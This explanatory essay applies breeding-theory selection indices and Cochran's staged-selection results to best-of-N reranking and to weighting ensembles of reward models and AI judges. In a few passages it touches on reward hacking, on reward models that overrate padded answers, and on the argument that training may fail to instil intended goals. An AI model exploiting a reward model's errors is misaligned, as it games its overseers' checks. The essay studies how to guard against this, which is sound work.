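# Selecting on several imperfect scores: what breeding theory says about reranking and reward-model ensembles

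## Selecting for a quality that cannot be measured directly

Selection on imperfect measurements means choosing the best members of a group when nobody can directly observe the quality that makes them best. Plant and animal breeders have long faced this problem, and since the 1930s they have had a mathematical theory for making such choices from several measurements. AI developers face a similar problem when they draw several answers from a model and keep the one that an automatic grader rates highest.

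A cattle breeder with 200 young bulls wants to know which of them will sire fast-growing calves. A bull's breeding value is what he passes on to his calves, and it cannot be measured directly. The breeder has each bull's own weight at an early age, which depends on his genes but also on his mother's milk, the pasture and luck. The breeder may later have the weights of calves from a few of the bulls, which are a better guide but take years and money to collect.

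A developer draws N answers to a prompt from a language model and wants to give the user the best one. The developer can't read them all, so they rely on reward models, which are trained to predict how good people or a stronger evaluator would find an AI output, and perhaps on a judge, a language model instructed to grade. Drawing N outputs and keeping the one that scores highest is called best-of-N. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the simplest way to use a learned reward model to choose among candidates. But when several reward models disagree about which answer is best, the developer has to decide how to combine their scores.

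The breeder and the developer both want to improve *true merit*, a quality they cannot see when selecting, such as a bull's breeding value or the real quality of an answer. They select using *scores*, which are imperfect measurements of true merit, such as a weight, a field trial, a reward model's output or a judge's grade. The *accuracy* of a score is its correlation with true merit among the candidates being compared, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The *selected fraction* is the share of candidates kept, which is one in N for best-of-N. *Selection intensity* is the difference between the average score of the kept candidates and that of all candidates, in standard deviations.

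If a quarter of the variance in early weight comes from differences in breeding value (a heritability of 0.25), the accuracy of a bull's own weight is the square root of that, 0.5. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on the genetics of selection, derives the accuracy of the average weight of n of his calves, each from a different mother, as √(n/(n + γ)), where γ = (4 − h²)/h² and h² is the heritability. Here γ is 15. The average of five calves is therefore as accurate as the bull's own weight, while fifteen calves raise the accuracy to 0.71 and forty-five raise it to 0.87.

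### The gain from selection

Let the score and true merit follow a joint normal distribution. A candidate whose score lies one standard deviation above the average then has an expected true merit that lies r standard deviations above the average, where r is the accuracy. This is ordinary regression. With an accuracy of 0.5, half of a high score's lead is, on average, real. If the kept candidates have scores that lie i standard deviations above the average, their true merit lies on average r × i standard deviations above it, and in the original units:

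**gain = accuracy × selection intensity × standard deviation of true merit**

The chapter gives the same product in words, as intensity times accuracy times "usable variation". Breeders often see it in an older form, the breeder's equation, in which the response to selection equals the heritability times the difference between the chosen parents' average and the herd's. If the parents average 7 units above the herd in a trait with heritability 0.3, their offspring should average 2.1 units above it.

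Better measurements raise accuracy, and having more candidates or selecting a smaller fraction of them raises intensity. The standard deviation of true merit is a property of the candidates themselves. Where it is near zero, no scoring method can help, because all the answers are about equally good.

For example, the intensity of best-of-16 is the expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an exact integral for the expected value of any ranked draw. For the largest of N draws, the integral reduces to N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx, where φ is the normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. For N = 16 it comes to about 1.77. Selecting on a score with accuracy 0.5 therefore raises true merit by 0.5 × 1.77, or about 0.88 standard deviations, on average.

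Breeding tables usually list a slightly higher intensity for the same selected fraction, because they assume an infinite population. The best sixteenth of an infinite population lies on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-16 has a lower average because it must take exactly one candidate from each group of sixteen. About 36 percent of these groups contain no candidate from the population's top sixteenth, so best-of-16 selects a lower-scoring one. Another 26 percent contain two or more, and best-of-16 discards all but one of them.

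| N | Intensity, best of N | Intensity, top 1/N of an infinite population | Gain at accuracy 0.5 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.67 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 1.62 |

Selection intensity grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000, a more than sixtyfold increase, does not quite double the gain, whereas doubling the accuracy does. Published results show this flattening, though seldom precisely enough to test the formula. *C2* (2026), which trains reward models to grade with the help of written rubrics, used one of them to pick answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The share of right answers was 43.9 percent at N = 4, 46.5 at N = 8 and 47.5 at N = 16. Those increases amount to five more right answers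 and then two more, too few to tell one curve from another.

When the number of measurements is fixed, measuring each candidate more often raises accuracy but lowers selection intensity. The textbook chapter gives the example of a breeder who can take 500 measurements and must keep at least 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once each allows an intensity of 1.75. Measuring 100 animals five times each lowers it to 0.79, so repeating measurements is better only if it multiplies accuracy by more than 2.2. A developer with sixteen judge calls can likewise grade sixteen answers once each or four answers four times each. The second plan has to raise accuracy by a factor of about 1.7 to match the first. Averaging four readings can at most double accuracy, and comes near that only when a single reading is almost pure noise.

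### Accuracy among which candidates?

The accuracy in the formula has to be measured among the candidates being chosen between, but the figures developers usually quote for a judge are not. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, had GPT-5 grade them, and compared the grades with stored reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers to all prompts but 0.27 within a single prompt, and choosing the top-graded answer captured only 21 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Some prompts draw poor answers from every model, and both the judge's grades and the reference scores are low for those prompts. This raises the overall correlation but doesn't help in choosing between four answers to the same prompt. There is also less variation to select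 on within a prompt, because only 19 percent of the variance in the reference scores lay within prompts, which makes the standard deviation there about 0.44 of the overall one.

Plant breeders faced the same distinction, but with the opposite effect on accuracy. In a method published in 1961, Gardner divided a maize field into blocks of similar ground and compared plants only with others in their block. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* reports that yields then rose by about 4 percent a year, whereas selection on the yields of individual plants had achieved very little. Removing the differences between blocks raised the accuracy because they were noise that hid the merit of the plants. Differences between prompts, by contrast, move score and reference together, so leaving them in makes the accuracy look higher than it is.

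Landesberg's data also allow a rough check on the gain formula. A perfect score has accuracy 1, so an imperfect score used on the same candidates should capture a share of the perfect gain equal to its accuracy. Five judges graded a common sample of 500 prompts. Their within-prompt correlations were 0.70, 0.47, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.23, and they captured 69, 44, 48, 24 and 19 percent of the possible improvement, respectively. The agreement is close for a formula that assumes normal variables, although the third judge captured more than the second despite its lower correlation. Landesberg concedes that the reference scores are only a stand-in for quality, so the check concerns the arithmetic of selection more than the merit of the judges.

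A judge's accuracy also falls as the candidates become more alike. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the comparison and kept the same judge, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the captured share to 67 percent. In a pilot of 24 prompts where every answer came from the same model, which is how developers normally run best-of-N, the captured share was 2 percent. The pilot is too small to estimate that share precisely, but the direction is what one would expect.

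A judge's success rate on pairs of answers can't replace the within-prompt figure either. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) asked judges to pick out a verified piece of work by a research agent, and they succeeded less often against four to seven flawed alternatives than against one. Some of the drop would occur even with random picks, which are right half the time in a pair and at most one time in five in the larger groups. The result shows that a pairwise success rate overstates how well best-of-N will do, but it does not establish that judges grade worse in groups.

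### Procedures for using several scores

With one score, the selector ranks the candidates by it. With several, breeders distinguish four procedures. The breeding literature mostly deals with several traits, such as milk yield and fertility, each with its own economic value. A candidate's true merit is then the sum of its breeding values for those traits, each weighted by the trait's economic value. The same framework covers several measurements of one trait. It also applies in AI, whether a developer has separate reward models for helpfulness and factual correctness or three reward models that are all meant to measure overall quality.

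*Tandem selection* improves one trait at a time. A breeder might select for milk yield for several generations, then for fertility. A single reranking can't do this because it has no generations. The closest equivalent in AI is training a model for one quality and then for another.

*Independent culling* sets a minimum for each score and rejects any candidate that falls below any minimum, however high its other scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a similar method, in which a reward model grades each step of a solution and the developer keeps the solution whose worst step scores highest. This has the same effect as raising one minimum for all steps until only one solution remains.

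*Index selection* combines each candidate's scores into one number, usually a weighted sum, and ranks the candidates by it. *Multiple Trait Selection*, by Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues, describes the index as the best linear prediction of breeding value, with weights that follow from the variances and covariances of the scores and of true merit. *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) traces its use to Fairfield Smith's work on plants in 1936 and Hazel's on animals a few years later. The training reward in *C2* is also a weighted sum, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on its three components.

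*Staged selection* discards candidates based on early scores and measures later scores only for the survivors. The breeder weighs all 200 bulls and pays for calf records on only the best 20. The developer runs a reward model that needs little compute on sixteen answers, then a judge that needs much more on the best four.

Index selection and independent culling can choose different answers from the same pair. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 standard deviations above average for helpfulness and 0.6 below average for correctness, while answer B scores 0.7 above average for helpfulness and 0.6 above average for correctness. An index that adds the two scores with equal weights ranks A higher, by 1.4 to 1.3. Independent culling that requires at least an average score on both qualities rejects A and keeps B.

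A selector can use staging and indexing together. Staging determines which scores to collect and on which candidates, and the index combines whatever scores are available. After a judge grades the last four answers, for example, the developer can rank them on an index of that grade and the reward model's earlier score. Breeders do the same when they keep a bull's early weight in the index after his calves have been weighed. Discarding the early scores wastes information the selector already has, and staging does not require it.

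### Where the comparison holds and where it stops

Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, separates two changes that selection causes: the chosen parents differ from the population they came from, and their offspring differ from that population too. Best-of-N involves only the first change, because the chosen answer goes to the user and has no descendants. Only the theory of selection within one generation therefore applies to it. Reranking is more favourable than breeding in one respect, because the user gets the full benefit of an answer 0.88 standard deviations above average. A bull with a breeding value that far above average has calves only 0.44 above it if his mates are average cows, because each parent contributes half.

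Training a model on its own selected outputs is closer to repeated breeding. The developer draws many answers, keeps the best, trains the model to produce more like them, and draws again from the changed model. Breeders can predict the offspring because, when many genes each have a small effect, the expected offspring mean equals the mean breeding value of the selected parents, and because sexual recombination keeps renewing the variation for the next round of selection. But no comparable law determines how much of the selected answers' advantage a retrained model keeps. Cloned plants may be a nearer parallel. They pass on their whole genotype, so the first round of selection gains at least as much as it would under sexual reproduction, but selection among them soon uses up the variation.

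A method can also look like breeding but lack inheritance. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) examined a system in which a language model proposes equations to fit data, and the best proposals go back into the prompt as "parents" for the next round. With the same budget, fresh proposals without parents did about as well. Their median error on new data was 0.049, against 0.045 for the evolving version, and each version solved 16 problems. Explicitly telling the model to combine the best parts of several parents raised the error to 0.200. The quality of the first, independent proposals predicted success. In this system, at least, selection worked as a single large best-of-N, with no inheritance between rounds.

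The comparison between training and breeding also appears in the debate about AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will fail to instil the intended goals, much as natural selection for reproduction produced people who use contraception. A recent forum post, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, replies that developers, like breeders and unlike nature, choose both the environment and what to reward, and cites dogs as a fairly reassuring result. The reply has some force against the original analogy, but it supposes that developers can choose exactly what they reward. Breeding theory instead assumes that the breeder fully controls the score but can influence the true merit behind it only through its correlation with the score.

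Breeders are also better placed to find out what that correlation is. With enough calves, they can learn a bull's breeding value almost exactly, because the accuracy of offspring records approaches 1 as their number grows. AI developers can do the equivalent only where experts or a formal check can later establish how good an answer was. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 wrote sixteen proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and human experts graded proofs to establish how good the best possible choice would be. Choosing by the median of five automatic gradings came close to that ceiling, while graders that only marked proofs right or wrong did much worse. The automatic grader had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a developer answering a new question will not have. Elsewhere, researchers use further scores to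 judge the choices. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) let newly trained reward models choose among eight answers, then measured the true merit of the choices with two other reward models, which are also imperfect.

A breeder also has to keep dozens of parents to avoid inbreeding, which limits the selection intensity. A developer can draw thousands of answers and keep only one, which reaches far into the extremes of the score, where the assumption of normal distributions has the least support. When answers are either right or wrong, true merit is not normally distributed at all. If each answer is right with probability 0.3, ten draws contain at least one right answer 97 percent of the time, and the result then depends on whether the score ranks a right answer first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb that with real reward models, results level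 off or decline somewhere beyond N of about 64 to 256. Under the gain formula, expected merit keeps rising with N, however slowly, as long as the accuracy is above zero. A levelling-off is hard to tell from that slow rise, but a decline means that the relation between score and merit has changed at the top of the range.

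## The case for combining all scores in one index

Breeders were adding up scores before they had a theory of how to weight them. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) describes an early method by Pearl and Surface that let the breeder choose the weights. Fairfield Smith's 1936 index calculated them instead. In 1951 the statistician William Cochran gave the strongest argument for this approach, which is that once the scores are known, no other rule beats ranking candidates by their expected merit given all their scores.

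### Cochran's theorem

Each candidate in a large group has a set of scores x, and m(x) is the average true merit of all candidates with exactly those scores. The breeder decides in advance what fraction to keep, say a quarter, and wants a rule based on x that gives the kept candidates the highest possible average merit. According to Cochran's theorem, the best rule keeps every candidate whose m(x) exceeds a cutoff c, with c set so that the rule keeps exactly a quarter.

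The proof compares the cutoff rule with any other rule that also keeps a quarter of the candidates. The results differ only in the candidates that one rule keeps and the other rejects. Because both rules keep the same total, the group kept only by the cutoff rule is the same size as the group kept only by the other rule. Every candidate in the first group has an expected merit above c, and every candidate in the second has an expected merit of c or less. Replacing the second group with the first therefore raises the average, so no other rule does better than the cutoff rule.

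Suppose a breeder keeps 50 of 200 bulls, and the cutoff rule and a rival rule agree on 40 of them. If the ten bulls that only the rival rule keeps have an average expected merit of 0.5 standard deviations, and the ten that only the cutoff rule keeps average 0.9, replacing the first ten with the second raises the average of the 50 by 10 × 0.4 / 50, or 0.08 standard deviations.

The argument does not depend on a normal distribution or a weighted sum. It holds even if expected merit bends, jumps or falls as a score rises, as long as each set of scores has an average merit. In best-of-N, whatever rule picks the answer, the expected merit of the pick is its m(x), which cannot exceed the highest m(x) among the N answers. This assumes only that, within one prompt, the other answers' scores add no information about a given answer's merit.

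This comparison includes independent culling, whatever minimums the breeder sets. It also includes any staged procedure, since rejecting a candidate on one early score is still a way of keeping some sets of scores and rejecting others. If every score is free and the breeder knows m(x), no set of thresholds or stages can do better than the cutoff on expected merit. At best they equal it, by keeping exactly the candidates with m(x) above c. This holds even if a false answer is worthless however well it reads. In that case, m(x) is low for any answer with a poor correctness score, so the cutoff rule rejects such answers without a separate minimum.

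The theorem concerns only the average. *Genetic change of multiple traits* (van der Werf, 2005) compares two bulls with the same estimated breeding value, one estimated from a progeny test with an accuracy of 0.95 and the other from his parents' records with an accuracy of 0.50. Their calves should be equally good on average, so a rule based on expected merit treats the bulls alike, although the second bull is more likely to turn out much better or much worse than estimated. A breeder who cares more about avoiding a bad bull than getting a good one has to include that preference in the definition of merit.

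### From expected merit to weights

To use the theorem, the selector has to know m(x). When scores and true merit follow a joint normal distribution, m(x) is a weighted sum of the scores, and a set of simultaneous equations gives the weights. With every quantity measured as a deviation from its average, the symbols are these:

- g is the list of a candidate's breeding values, one for each trait, and a is the list of economic values. True merit is a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …, the sum over all traits.
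- x is the list of scores, and b is the list of weights to find. The index is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, the sum over all scores.
- P is the covariance matrix of the scores, with their variances on the diagonal.
- G holds the covariance of each score with each breeding value, with one row per score and one column per trait.

The best weights make the average squared gap between true merit and the index as small as possible. At that point the gap is uncorrelated with every score, because otherwise a small change in the weight on the correlated score would shrink the gap further. So each score must have the same covariance with the index as it has with true merit. The covariances of the scores with the index are P b, and their covariances with true merit are G a. This gives the Smith-Hazel equations:

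**P b = G a**

Under joint normality, uncorrelated variables are also independent. So once the selector has computed the index, the scores contain no further information about merit, and the index equals m(x). Smith derived these weights differently, using calculus to maximize the response to selection. According to Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, Cochran was the first to recognize the index as the best linear predictor of merit. The accuracy of the index is its standard deviation divided by that of true merit.

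Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, lists the constants a breeder needs: the relative economic value, standard deviation and heritability of each trait, and the phenotypic and genetic correlations between each pair. Two traits require eight numbers, and five require thirty-five. Breeding researchers still solve Hazel's equations. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* applies them to three crop traits with economic values of 0.70, −0.15 and 0.15. It also includes an index by Pesek and Baker, which uses the gain the breeder wants in each trait instead of economic values.

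Without normality, the same weights still give the best linear predictor, but Cochran's guarantee applies to m(x), which may be curved. A linear index can still rank answers as well as m(x) in some cases where merit takes only two values, right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers and those of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix. The log odds that an answer is right are then a constant plus a weighted sum of its scores, where the weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference in means. Since the probability of being right rises with the log odds, ranking by this sum gives the same order as ranking by m(x).

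Statisticians call this weighted sum the linear discriminant function, and Smith called his index a discriminant function. Fisher (1938), in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements*, cites Smith among the sources for the result that this function separates groups better than any other linear function. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, arrive at the same formula for pooling several models' judgements on questions with two possible answers.

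### The scores' covariance and the traits' covariance

The matrices P and G are easy to confuse, but a cattle example from van der Werf shows how much they can differ. A breeder records each animal's weight, with a standard deviation of 17 kg and a heritability of 0.40, and its daily feed intake, with a standard deviation of 2 kg and a heritability of 0.25. The correlation between the two records is 0.20, but the correlation between the two breeding values, which reflects shared genes, is 0.50. The records are less correlated because they also include variation from the environment.

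P therefore has 289 and 4 on the diagonal and 6.8 off the diagonal. If the breeder wants only heavier cattle, G a contains the genetic variance of weight, 115.6, and its genetic covariance with feed intake, 5.38. The solution gives the weight record a coefficient of 0.384 and the feed record a coefficient of 0.692. Feed intake has no economic value here, but its record gets a positive coefficient because heavy eaters tend to carry genes for growth. At a selection intensity of 1, the index raises weight by 6.93 kg, about 2 percent more than the 6.80 kg from selecting on the weight record alone.

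If each kilogram of feed intake costs four times what a kilogram of weight is worth, the index weights become 0.331 and −0.218, and the breeder selects against heavy eaters. At a cost that van der Werf considers more realistic, half the value of a kilogram of weight, the index weight on the feed record turns positive again. The breeder should then favour animals that eat more, because the extra growth their intake predicts is worth more than the feed. The index weight on a score thus depends on the information it gives about overall merit, and it can have the opposite sign to the value of the trait the score measures.

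If a breeder mistakenly fills G with the covariances of the records, G equals P and the equations give b = a. The index then multiplies each raw record by its economic value and adds the results. In the example with the high feed cost, this index has an accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the correct index, so it loses about 8 percent of the gain.

The shortcut is correct when the inputs are all best predictions of breeding values from a single model of all the traits. In that case, as *Selection index theory for populations under directional and stabilizing selection* explains, G equals P. These predictions already account for noise and for the information each trait provides about the others, so the only weights they need are the economic values. A developer who adds a helpfulness score and a correctness score, weighted by how much each quality matters, implicitly treats both as predictions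 of this kind, which they may not be if they come from reward models trained separately on different data.

### Several scores for one quality

The equations simplify when several reward models all measure the same overall quality. If each score equals true merit plus an error independent of merit, and the errors have covariance matrix Σ, then each entry of P is the variance of merit plus the matching entry of Σ, and each entry of G a is the variance of merit. For P b = G a to hold, all entries of Σ b must be equal. The weights are therefore proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**, the inverse error covariance matrix times a vector of ones.

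The index's error is smallest when it has the same covariance with each score's error. If it had a lower covariance with one of them, shifting some weight to that score would reduce the index's error. When the scores' errors are independent, each score's weight is proportional to one over its error variance.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive weights of this form for panels of AI judges. Assuming that the judges' errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, they show that the chosen answer's expected shortfall from the best of K answers is at most 2√(2v log K). When the errors are normal, v is the error variance of the combined score. The inverse-covariance weights minimize v. The bound is loose. With 16 answers, a merit variance of 1 and v = 0.75, it is 4.1 standard deviations, whereas choosing at random loses only about 1.8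 on average. The bound supports the choice of weights but gives little idea of the size of the gain.

The vector of ones assumes that every score rises by one unit when merit rises by one unit, so Afrin and Shihab first calibrate the judges to a common scale. They also define the error covariance within a single prompt, since best-of-N selects among responses to the same prompt. To estimate that covariance, a developer needs an outside measurement of quality, because the scores alone can't reveal an error they all share.

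Adding a second score may not improve accuracy if both scores get equal weight. In a small example, true merit has a variance of 1, and two reward models measure it with independent errors whose variances are 1 and 3. The first model's score alone has an accuracy of √(1/(1 + 1)), or 0.707. The plain mean of the two scores has an error variance of (1 + 3)/4, which is again 1, so its accuracy is also 0.707.

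For the index, P has 2 and 4 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and both entries of G a are 1. The resulting weights are 3/7 for the sharper score and 1/7 for the noisier one. Only their three-to-one ratio matters for ranking, so the developer can use 0.75 and 0.25 instead. With these weights, the error variance falls to 0.75 and the accuracy rises to 0.756. This raises the expected gain in best-of-16 from 1.25 to 1.34 standard deviations.

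When the errors are correlated, the weights change as follows, scaled so that they add up to 1:

| Error correlation | Weight on sharper score | Weight on noisier score | Accuracy of index | Accuracy of plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.756 | 0.707 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.721 | 0.665 |
| 0.577 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.632 |
| 0.8 | 1.31 | −0.31 | 0.730 | 0.609 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | −0.63 | 0.779 | 0.600 |

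The index never does worse than the sharper score alone, because it can give the noisier score zero weight. The plain mean does worse than the sharper score whenever the errors are positively correlated. Weighting by error variance alone, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 here, beats the sharper score up to an error correlation of 0.385 and does worse beyond that.

*Governed Human-AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations with a larger panel of estimators. When errors were independent, weighting each estimator by the inverse of its mean squared error reduced the average error by 42 percent relative to the best single estimator. At an error correlation of 0.6 the reduction was only 4.4 percent, and at 0.8 the weighted estimate was 4.8 percent worse than the best single estimator. Weights fitted by regression, which accounts for the correlations, were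 still 1.7 percent better than the best single estimator at 0.8, because the regression gave more weight to the strongest estimators. These figures measure estimation error rather than gains from selection, but correlations matter for the same reason in both.

### Negative weights

The noisier score should get a negative weight when the error correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger, even though the score still rises with true merit. Here that ratio is 1/√3, or about 0.577. At exactly that correlation, the noisier score should get no weight.

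Subtracting the sharper score from the noisier one cancels the merit in both and leaves only error. If the errors are closely correlated, an answer that the noisier model rates much higher than the sharper one has probably been overrated by both. Suppose both reward models overrate padded answers, and the noisier one does so more strongly. A large difference then suggests padding, and the developer should lower the sharper score. At an error correlation of 0.8, the best correction is 0.31 times the difference, which gives the weights of 1.31 and −0.31 in the table. The accuracy of the index rises again at high correlations because the noisier score becomes a better measure of the sharper score's error.

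Breeders meet the same effect when they combine an animal's own record with the average of its full siblings. The siblings' average is informative because they share genes with the animal, but they also share an environment with it. In van der Werf's calculations for ten siblings and a heritability of 0.30, the siblings' average gets a weight of 0.49 if there is no shared environment and 0.21 if the shared environment accounts for 15 percent of the variance. With the same 15 percent, the weight reaches zero at a heritability of 0.70 and is negative above that. The animal's own record is then so informative about its genes that the siblings' average is mainly useful as a measure of how favourable their shared environment was.

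Practitioners still have reasons to distrust such weights. Suppose one answer scores 1.5 with the sharper model and 3.0 with the noisier one, while another scores 1.3 with both. With weights of 1.31 and −0.31, the index ranks the second answer higher, by 1.30 to 1.03, even though it scored lower with both models. That is the right choice if the error correlation is 0.8. If the correlation is actually 0.4, the same weights have an accuracy of only 0.64, and the sharper score alone would have been more accurate.

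Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, conclude that this habit has its merits but is not optimal. They find that weights turn negative when the forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that estimates of the weights then vary widely. In a variant of the worked example with error variances of 1 and 1.2, raising the error correlation from 0.90 to 0.95 changes the weight on the noisier score from 0.06 to −0.34.

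Refusing negative weights is a precaution that often sacrifices little of the gain. In the original example, it means using only the more accurate score once the error correlation passes 0.577. That gives up 3 percent of the gain at a correlation of 0.8 and 9 percent at 0.9. A developer who isn't sure of the correlation can reasonably accept such a loss. With more than two scores, the developer has to solve for the best weights again under the restriction, which is a standard quadratic programming problem. As Afrin and Shihab point out, computing the unrestricted weights and deleting the negative ones is not enough.

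### Combining reward models in practice

Wang and colleagues build an index for choosing among sampled answers without first estimating a covariance matrix. The scores it combines include reward-model outputs and the log probabilities that one or more language models assign to an answer. To set the weights, they sample several answers to each of a few prompts and obtain the true reward for each answer. They then adjust the weights step by step to increase the average true reward of the answers the index would select. For mathematics problems with known solutions, the true rewards can be obtained by checking the answers.

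This procedure directly targets the merit of the selected answer, which is what Cochran's theorem concerns, without first predicting each candidate's merit. It also allows negative weights, which Wang and colleagues intend for reward models so badly misaligned that their reversed rankings are closer to the truth. In the worked example, the noisier score deserves a negative weight even though it points in the right direction. Wang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about images, where they made an artificial reward model favour wrong answers at a chosen rate, and on mathematics problems with a pool of four language models. They report that fitting the weights made selection more robust to faulty rewards while preserving performance.

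Simple averaging has had less success. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines two common kinds of reward model. A Bradley-Terry model learns to give each answer a single score, using pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The method assumes that the probability of a preference depends on the difference between the two scores. A multi-objective model learns to predict separate ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Preference pairs are easier to collect than detailed ratings, so the multi-objective model is usually weaker.

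Zhang and colleagues first trained the two models separately, combined their scores and used the result for best-of-N, with N ranging from 1 to 405 and prompts unlike those in the training data. The combination did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone when measured with a larger reward model that stood in for true merit. They conclude that a weak multi-objective model can become a bottleneck. The worked example suggests a narrower explanation, that the weights were at fault. A fixed average can easily do worse than the better of its two scores, whereas an index with the right weights would have reduced the weaker model's share, to zero if necessary. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because Zhang and colleagues did not fit weights to the two models' errors.

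Their solution was to train both kinds of score together on a shared network, with one output for the overall preference and others for the attributes. The joint model selected better answers than either the separately trained pair or the Bradley-Terry model alone. Using only its overall score worked about as well as averaging that score with the attribute ratings. Joint training may already have brought the information from the attribute ratings into the overall score, so that averaging added little.

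Breeders often divide the work similarly. They first estimate a breeding value for each trait from the records on all the traits, then add up the estimates, weighted by economic value. Van der Werf notes that farmers find this two-step version much easier to grasp than index weights on raw records. When the first step uses the right covariances, both versions rank the animals identically.

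## The case for selecting in stages

Cochran's theorem assumes that every candidate already has every score. In practice, each score costs money, and some scores arrive late, such as the weights of a bull's calves. Measuring the expensive score on every candidate spends most of the budget on candidates that are already unlikely to win, judging by their cheap scores. Staged selection drops those candidates early and uses the savings to start with a larger pool or measure the survivors more precisely.

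This is consistent with the theorem, which only compares rules that use the same measurements. A breeder on a budget also decides which measurements to pay for. Cochran analysed that decision too, and his formula for the gain from two-stage selection is still used.

### The gain from two stages

A breeder keeps the candidates whose first score x₁ exceeds a cutoff k₁, measures the survivors again, and keeps those whose second-stage score x₂ exceeds a cutoff k₂. The second-stage score can be an index of everything measured so far. All three variables (x₁, x₂ and true merit) are in standard deviations from the average of the original, unselected population. If they follow a joint normal distribution, the average merit of the finally selected candidates is

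**gain = (ρ₁ z₁ I₂ + ρ₂ z₂ I₁) / (a₁ a₂)**

- ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the accuracies of x₁ and x₂ in the unselected population.
- a₁ is the fraction that survives the first stage, and a₂ is the fraction of those survivors that the breeder keeps at the second, so a₁a₂ is the overall selected fraction.
- z₁ and z₂ are the heights of the standard normal density at k₁ and k₂.
- I₂ is the probability that a candidate exactly at the first cutoff passes the second. If ρ is the correlation between x₁ and x₂, I₂ = 1 − Φ((k₂ − ρk₁)/√(1 − ρ²)).
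- I₁ is the probability that a candidate exactly at the second cutoff passed the first. Its formula is the same with k₁ and k₂ exchanged.

The derivation uses a property of normal variables that follows from integration by parts. The covariance of merit with any function g(x₁, x₂) equals ρ₁ times the average slope of g in the x₁ direction plus ρ₂ times its average slope in the x₂ direction. Here g is 1 for the candidates the breeder keeps and 0 for all others, so it is flat except at the cutoffs, where it jumps from 0 to 1. The jump at k₁ matters only for candidates that also pass k₂, so the average slope is z₁I₂ in the x₁ direction and, by the same reasoning, z₂I₁ in the x₂ direction. Because merit averages zero over the whole population, its covariance with g is the average merit of the kept candidates times the share kept, a₁a₂. Dividing the covariance by that share gives the formula.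 Without a second stage, the formula reduces to ρ₁z₁/a₁, the usual product of accuracy and selection intensity.

Cochran applied the formula to a two-year crop trial that has the same number of plots each year and keeps one variety in 24 at the end. Suppose there are 240 varieties and 240 plots a year, and a single plot has an accuracy of 0.5, so its error variance is three times the variance of merit.

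If the breeder grows every variety in both years and selects only at the end, each variety has two plots and the accuracy is √(1/(1 + 3/2)), or 0.632. The intensity for selecting one in 24 is 2.138, so the gain is 1.352 standard deviations. If the breeder makes the whole selection after the first year, the second year's plots contribute nothing and the gain is 0.5 × 2.138, or 1.069 standard deviations.

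The staged plan keeps 40 varieties after the first year, which is one sixth, and grows each of them on six plots in the second year. The survivors then have seven plots each, and the average of seven has an accuracy of √(1/(1 + 3/7)), or 0.837. Its correlation with the first year's score is 0.5/0.837, or 0.598. The first cutoff is 0.967, and a second cutoff of 1.462 leaves one variety in 24. With these values z₁ is 0.250, z₂ is 0.137, I₂ is 0.135 and I₁ is 0.453, so the gain is

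24 × (0.5 × 0.250 × 0.135 + 0.837 × 0.137 × 0.453) ≈ 1.65.

Cochran's own figure is 1.649, which is 22 percent more than the gain from testing everything twice, for the same number of plots.

A developer with 48 judge calls faces the same choice. They can grade 24 answers twice each, or grade all 24 once and then grade the four highest-scoring answers six more times each. Cochran's figures assume a large population, but the developer must choose one answer from 24, which lowers all the gains and narrows the advantage of staging to about 18 percent.

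| Plan | Gain, large population | Gain, one group of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Select after one reading of each candidate | 1.069 | 0.97 |
| Read every candidate twice, then select | 1.352 | 1.23 |
| Read every candidate once, then the best sixth six more times | 1.649 | 1.45 |

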